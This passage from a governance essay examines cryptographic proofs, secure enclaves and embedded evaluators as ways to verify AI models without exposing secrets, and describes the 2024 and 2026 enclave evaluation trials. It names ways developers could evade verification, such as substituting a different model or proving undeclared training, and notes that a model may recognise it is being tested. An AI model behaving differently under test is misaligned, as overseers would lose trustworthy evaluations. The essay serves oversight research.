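One H100 would take about 47 minutes to generate the proof for a test of 300 questions at 1,024 tokens each, which is easily practical for an occasional safety test. But the test would not be double-blind, because the developer has to read the questions to run the model and produce the proof. An evaluator who wants to keep them secret still needs an enclave or one of the slower techniques.

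Using FlashProve to prove every answer a company sells would take 72 to 94 times the computing of ordinary use. Proving only a random sample would reduce this. Proving one answer in a hundred, for example, would add roughly 70–90% to the company's computing. Suppose a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, and checkers demanded proofs for 100 answers chosen at random after the company had sent them. The company would escape detection with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

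Xia and colleagues also list a result from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second with the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one H100. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the launch by the IT company noze, Attestable's technical post calls these "alpha results", does not name the proof system and does not analyse its soundness. The review does not mention whether the proofs hide the weights. Gemma's weights are public, so the benchmark did not depend on hiding them. FlashProve is easier to scrutinise because its code is public and its developers proved the protocol's soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

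### Proofs about training and finished models

A developer may instead want to prove that it carried out a training step as declared, on the data and weights it had committed to. VeriLoRA does this for a form of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The VeriLoRA paper reports that proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model and measured proving times 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step.

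Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, at 249 seconds per step, would take almost three days, which a regulator could accept. Proving the full training of a leading model is far from feasible. If the proof takes a thousand times as much computation as the training, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

Developers can avoid most of this work by committing to intermediate results as they train and having an auditor check random parts of the run later. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that works this way and slowed training by 11–36%. But the system checks those parts by rerunning them in trusted hardware, so it still requires trusting the chip maker.

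The audits of Liang and colleagues skip the training process and prove something about the finished model. The order of events matters here:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text or how likely it is to refuse certain requests.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test material.
4. The developer proves the score that the committed model gets on it.

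The developer sees the tests too late to train this model on them, but could train a later model on them, so the next audit needs new tests. For a model with 13 billion weights running on 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds to produce a proof and less than half a second to check it. These times cover the model's main operations but not a complete audit.

An audit of this kind shows what a model does on the auditor's tests, but not how the developer made it. Such an audit might be enough to check compliance with a rule about capabilities, but enforcing a rule against training on certain data would require a proof about the training itself.

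### From tax audits to warheads

The idea of proving that an institution follows an approved procedure predates these systems. Garfinkel describes a proposal by Joshua Kroll for "accountable algorithms". Suppose a tax agency uses a secret program to choose whom to audit. An oversight body approves the program, and the agency attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. The people selected can then confirm that the approved program chose them without learning how it works, and the oversight body can confirm that the agency uses this program without seeing anyone's tax records. An AI company could do the same with an approved model.

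Garfinkel's other example is about nuclear disarmament. Inspectors want to know that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, but the country cannot let them study the design. A 2014 paper in *Nature* proposed a physical version of the game with the cups. The inspectors shine neutrons through a warhead onto a set of detectors, which would normally produce an image that reveals the design. But before the test, the host country secretly loads the detectors with the negative of that image. With a real warhead, the two add up to the same count everywhere and the inspectors see a blank picture. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead, so a host who prepared a special set for a dummy would probably get caught.

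These cases led Garfinkel to hope for less intrusive verification of agreements in general. Inspections under chemical weapons agreements can expose companies' business secrets, and if inspections are too intrusive, countries may reject an agreement that would benefit them all. For agreements about algorithms, a country could prove that it uses only algorithms with approved features while keeping their other details secret.

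*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control deployed AI models on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs. But the paper finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the situation a treaty would have to deal with.

### The wrong model

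A company could run the agreed tests on a cautious model, produce valid proofs and then sell a different model. Publishing the commitment with the test results addresses this, because customers can then demand proofs that refer to the same commitment. This works well for models that the public uses, but not for a model that the company uses only internally, because nobody outside receives its answers or can ask for a proof.

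The commitment also doesn't show how capable the committed model is. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider picks weights that make a large model do no more useful computation than a much smaller one. The proof is still valid, since those weights did produce the answer. A customer who wants a capable model therefore needs test scores for the committed model as well as proofs.

Software can also prove less than its designers intended. Xia and colleagues found that in the version of zkLLM they modified for their experiments, someone could change the weight values and the proof would still pass. FlashProve's computer-checked proofs make this kind of error less likely, but its developers do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

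### False data

Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, raises the objection to this approach that cryptography can only prove how one number relates to another. A lab could prove that its log contains 12 safety incidents, but no calculation on the log can show that staff recorded every incident. Similarly, a developer could prove that it trained a model on a certain dataset and that the dataset contains no file from a banned list. Both proofs would still be valid if the dataset contained lightly edited copies of the banned files.

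Someone has to show that the numbers match the real world. A measuring device can sign its readings, for example, but then everyone has to trust the device and whoever installed it. The warhead inspectors have this problem too, because they can confirm that two objects match but need one they know is real. They might get it by choosing a warhead at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a country would not arm its missiles with dummies.

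### Undeclared training runs

An agreement to limit AI training would be hardest to verify if a country could train a model in secret. Garfinkel points out that zero-knowledge proofs are no more powerful than ordinary ways of demonstrating a claim. Proving that some banned material exists nowhere in a country is much harder than proving that something exists. Similarly, a country can use the records of a training run as a witness that the run took place, but it has no file it could use as a witness that no other run did.

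Verifiers can partly get around the difficulty of proving a negative by accounting for how the chips were used. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it proves that declared work used 7 million of them, at most 200,000 remain for secret work. This method needs proofs of how much computation went into training a model, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions research on them. Verifiers would also have to make sure that the country hasn't counted any computation twice.

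But the sum is reliable only if the figure of 10,000 chips is correct. A country with an unregistered data centre could account for every registered chip and still break the agreement. Finding that data centre depends on inspectors, sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers. They have a reasonable chance of exposing a run that needs thousands of chips for months, but a much lower chance of exposing a small run.

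## Should governance researchers learn these tools?

The argument for learning these tools has four premises:

1. Outsiders often cannot check facts about AI systems because checking would expose someone's secrets.
2. Privacy-enhancing technologies ease this conflict at a bearable cost.
3. Using them well takes judgement about governance as well as engineering skill.
4. Governance researchers would gain enough from learning them to justify the time.

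The conclusion needs all four. Someone could accept that the tools work and still think policy researchers should leave them to cryptographers.

### Secrets and trusted evaluators

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* reports that owners of AI systems have been reluctant to give outside researchers access because they worry about their users' data, their security and their intellectual property. Researchers who do get access typically have to sign a long legal agreement, work in a secure room or accept tight limits on their questions. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights so that the evaluator could keep a benchmark secret.

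But companies can also share secrets with people they trust, which requires no cryptography. Garfinkel discusses a similar objection to blockchains, that existing institutions may be "good enough". If a bank keeps reliable records, its customers have little reason to replace it with a blockchain. Likewise, if an AI company lets a few outsiders see its secrets under an agreement, those outsiders can tell everyone else what they concluded.

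Two companies began trying this in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, would get employee-like access for a team of six. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The company cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each of which works under different terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to a handful of models. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only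 internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements do not keep that promise.

METR has already published some results from Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So an evaluator who depends on a company's permission can still publish an unwelcome finding. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was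 that the information could help other developers go faster. Readers have METR's conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. (For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, so reports with only narrow redactions may show more.)

Some people don't think METR deserves that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote this, are some evidence of independence, but Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access.

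Cryptography could replace only part of this trust. If METR's conclusion depended on one number, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without help, Anthropic could commit to its logs and prove that they give that number. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and no proof can show which one is right. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a machine learning model as a trusted intermediary for problems that cryptography can't yet handle. A model might be able to assess the evidence and reveal only its conclusion, but everyone would then need a reason to trust the model's judgement.

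Trusted evaluators are therefore good enough for some purposes, and better than cryptography for open-ended investigation, but they leave at least two gaps. First, these agreements mainly protect the company. Transluce will use devices that OpenAI provides, so if it ran a secret test on them, it would have to trust OpenAI not to read the questions. Second, a company will admit only a few groups, and on its own terms. For example, OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and a foreign government might not accept that condition for its own officials. The premise about secrets is true for evaluators with secret tests and for parties that have no institution they both trust, such as rival countries.

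### The pilots

OpenMined credits the Christchurch Call, Twitter and Microsoft with early funding and support for PySyft. The Call, an initiative against terrorist content online that New Zealand and France started after the 2019 mosque shootings, was behind the plan to open the two companies' recommender systems to outside researchers. OpenMined also reports that working with companies revealed practical problems that were largely missing from academic papers, such as how to connect two organisations without opening new holes in a firewall, or what to do when they update their software at different times. OpenMined's history of PySyft is evidence that the early partnerships improved the software, but not that they improved oversight of social media, because it mentions no findings about the platforms' recommendations.

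*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the procedure in their 2024 trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of a secret model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Each side also made a fake version of its material in the same format, which a researcher could use to write the test. Both organisations then read and signed the code before an enclave in Microsoft's cloud ran it on the real material.

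The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. They spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and agreeing on the computation. The organisers also wanted to assess how long each organisation took to get internal approval for the pilot. That step could easily have taken the longest, but they published no figure.

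The trials announced in August 2026 used real secrets. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. In one trial, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, evaluated the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff judged them. In the other trial, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

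Some of the code in these trials was secret, as well as the data. In 2024 both sides could read everything that the enclave would run, but Google did not want to reveal all the code that runs Gemini. PySyft lets the code's owner hide parts of it, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows that the hidden code cannot leak the prompts.

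Google did not fully meet this condition. Some of Gemini's code used Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Two further weaknesses were that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its public source code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Users of an enclave normally rely on the cloud company and the chip maker not to collude against them. In this case the cloud company, Google, was also the company under test. It supplied code that the evaluator could not fully inspect, and it vouched for the enclave. AVERI's prompts were safer than on an ordinary API, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

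Trask and colleagues don't report scores, the number of prompts or running times. Their figure of less than 5% for the enclave's computing overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not the trials. They say the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. The trials are good evidence that organisations with real secrets can complete the process, but weaker evidence that the amount of work is manageable, because nobody has published how many hours lawyers and engineers spent. Larger models will also need many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

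Enclaves did all the confidential computing in these trials, so a policy researcher who had spent a month on the mathematics of homomorphic encryption would have been of little help to AVERI. This is a good reason to start with hashes, signatures and attestation. But some of the theory helps describe what an enclave should do. Trask and colleagues explain their design with a classic puzzle from multiparty computation, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. An enclave can solve it by running a short program that both have read. Separately, zero-knowledge proofs can show customers that the model answering them is the one that passed the test.

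### Who has to decide what

AVERI's decision to go ahead was only partly technical. An engineer could explain that some of the code was hidden and what that code might do, but whether to accept the risk depended on the purpose of the test. The risk may be acceptable for a pilot, but a government deciding whether a company may release a model that could help make biological weapons might reasonably refuse to accept it.

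In PySyft's design, whoever sets up the enclave can shut it down but has no other special power. A developer who set it up could therefore stop a test that seemed to be going badly. Cryptography can't force a machine to keep running, but a contract could require both sides to report every shutdown, and a regulator could treat an unexplained one as a failed test. The parties also have to decide who receives the answers, who checks the attestation and whether the evaluator may publish a bad result.

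Governance organisations should hire specialists to build and check the software, rather than expect their researchers to do it. Transport ministries employ engineers and don't expect every official to know how to design a bridge. An institute with one good security engineer will do this work better than one with ten policy researchers who have each read an introduction.

A cryptography specialist still needs people who understand the rule or agreement in question to explain what to protect and what would count as a failure. The specialist's advice can also be biased. Much of the expertise on double-blind tests is at OpenMined, which makes the software, and at Google, which sells the cloud service and owns the tested model. An evaluator needs someone on its own side who can question their proposals. These are reasons for a team to have both kinds of knowledge, with enough overlap for its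 members to understand each other, but not for every governance researcher to learn the tools.

### Surveillance and narrower audits

The tools could also do harm. Garfinkel discusses the prospect of "privacy-preserving" surveillance, in which the authorities find what they are looking for without reading everything else. Police might search millions of encrypted messages for a known kidnapper's phone number and see only the matches. But a government could use the same system to search for criticism of its leaders. That search would be unjust even though everyone else's messages stayed private. It might also meet less resistance, because officials could truthfully say they had not read most people's messages.

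This is a serious objection to building or funding some of these systems, but a weaker one to understanding them, because opponents of an unjust system also need to explain what is wrong with it. Someone who knows that hiding the messages is different from controlling the search can ask who chooses the search terms and who can refuse them, though a government can still ignore those questions.

A less obvious danger is that a company could offer a double-blind test in place of closer inspection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with testing only the finished model:

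- A model may do harm inside the company long before its release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- The model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo is an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the points are sound. A double-blind test keeps the questions secret from the developer, but the model still has to process them and may infer their purpose.

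The tools can be used to examine more than a finished model. EleutherAI, an AI research group, worked with OpenMined on a demonstration in which outside evaluators could query a secret training dataset without seeing the data. But someone has to think of each query in advance, and the owner has to approve it. An evaluator inside the company can notice something odd in a log and ask an employee about it, though the evaluator may not be free to publish the answer. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Because the two approaches find different things, a regulator should be suspicious of a company that offers one as a reason to refuse the other.

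### How much there is to learn

"Learning cryptography" could mean a weekend of reading or a doctorate, so it helps to separate three levels of skill. The times below are rough guesses because they depend on what a person already knows.

| Level | What the person can do | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Find the gaps in a claim that a system is private or verified | The main concepts and little mathematics; perhaps a few days |
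| Specifying | Write down what a system must hide, what it must prove and whom it may rely on | Close knowledge of one or two tools, practice on a real case and an engineer to consult; perhaps a few months |
| Building | Design and write the system, and find its flaws | Advanced training in cryptography or security; usually years |

In their announcement of the 2026 trials, Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. A reader who knows what attestation does would ask who verified the attestation and whether the evaluator could read all the code. The answers are in the technical paper, and they weaken the claim.

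At the specifying level, a researcher could turn those weaknesses into requirements for the next test. For example:

- The evaluator, or someone it chooses, must be able to verify the attestation without using the developer's services.
- The hash of the tested weights must match the one that the developer has published for the model on sale.
- The final report must mention every time that anyone stopped the enclave.

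Each requirement is short, but its writer must know what enclaves can prove and where a developer might cheat. An engineer would then have to say whether the requirements are feasible.

Building these tools is much harder, and a governance researcher who wants to do it is in effect changing profession. The paper on the 2026 trials has thirty authors from five organisations, and PySyft took nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), which offers blueprints for designers of such systems, is a dissertation.

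Garfinkel was not an expert either when the project began, and his report is still a reasonable way to reach the reading level. For more depth, it recommends Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a series of blog posts called "Explaining SNARKs" and a paper by Lindell and Pinkas on multiparty computation. None of these is mainly about enclaves, which the trials relied on, so the write-ups of the 2024 and 2026 trials are a better place to learn about them.

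There is little public evidence that learning these tools helps governance researchers. The governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme, included Garfinkel's report among its readings, and TYPE III AUDIO recorded it for the students. This shows that the course's organisers thought an introduction worthwhile, but not whether any student later used it.

Funders have supported the field mainly by paying for software. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, for example, has made a multi-year commitment to OpenMined's work on secure evaluation. NIST hopes to develop voluntary standards from its own work with OpenMined, and someone will have to write them, which suggests some demand for people who can specify what a system should do. But NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), doesn't mention training or new jobs,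 and a few experts might be enough.

Better evidence would be job descriptions that ask policy researchers for these skills, or policies that improved because their authors had them. Without that evidence, a few days of reading is still fairly easy to justify, because it takes little time and companies are already making claims that need checking. Months of study are harder to justify, because researchers could spend that time learning how to test models or how regulation works, and those with no particular system to specify might forget most of the cryptography before they need it.
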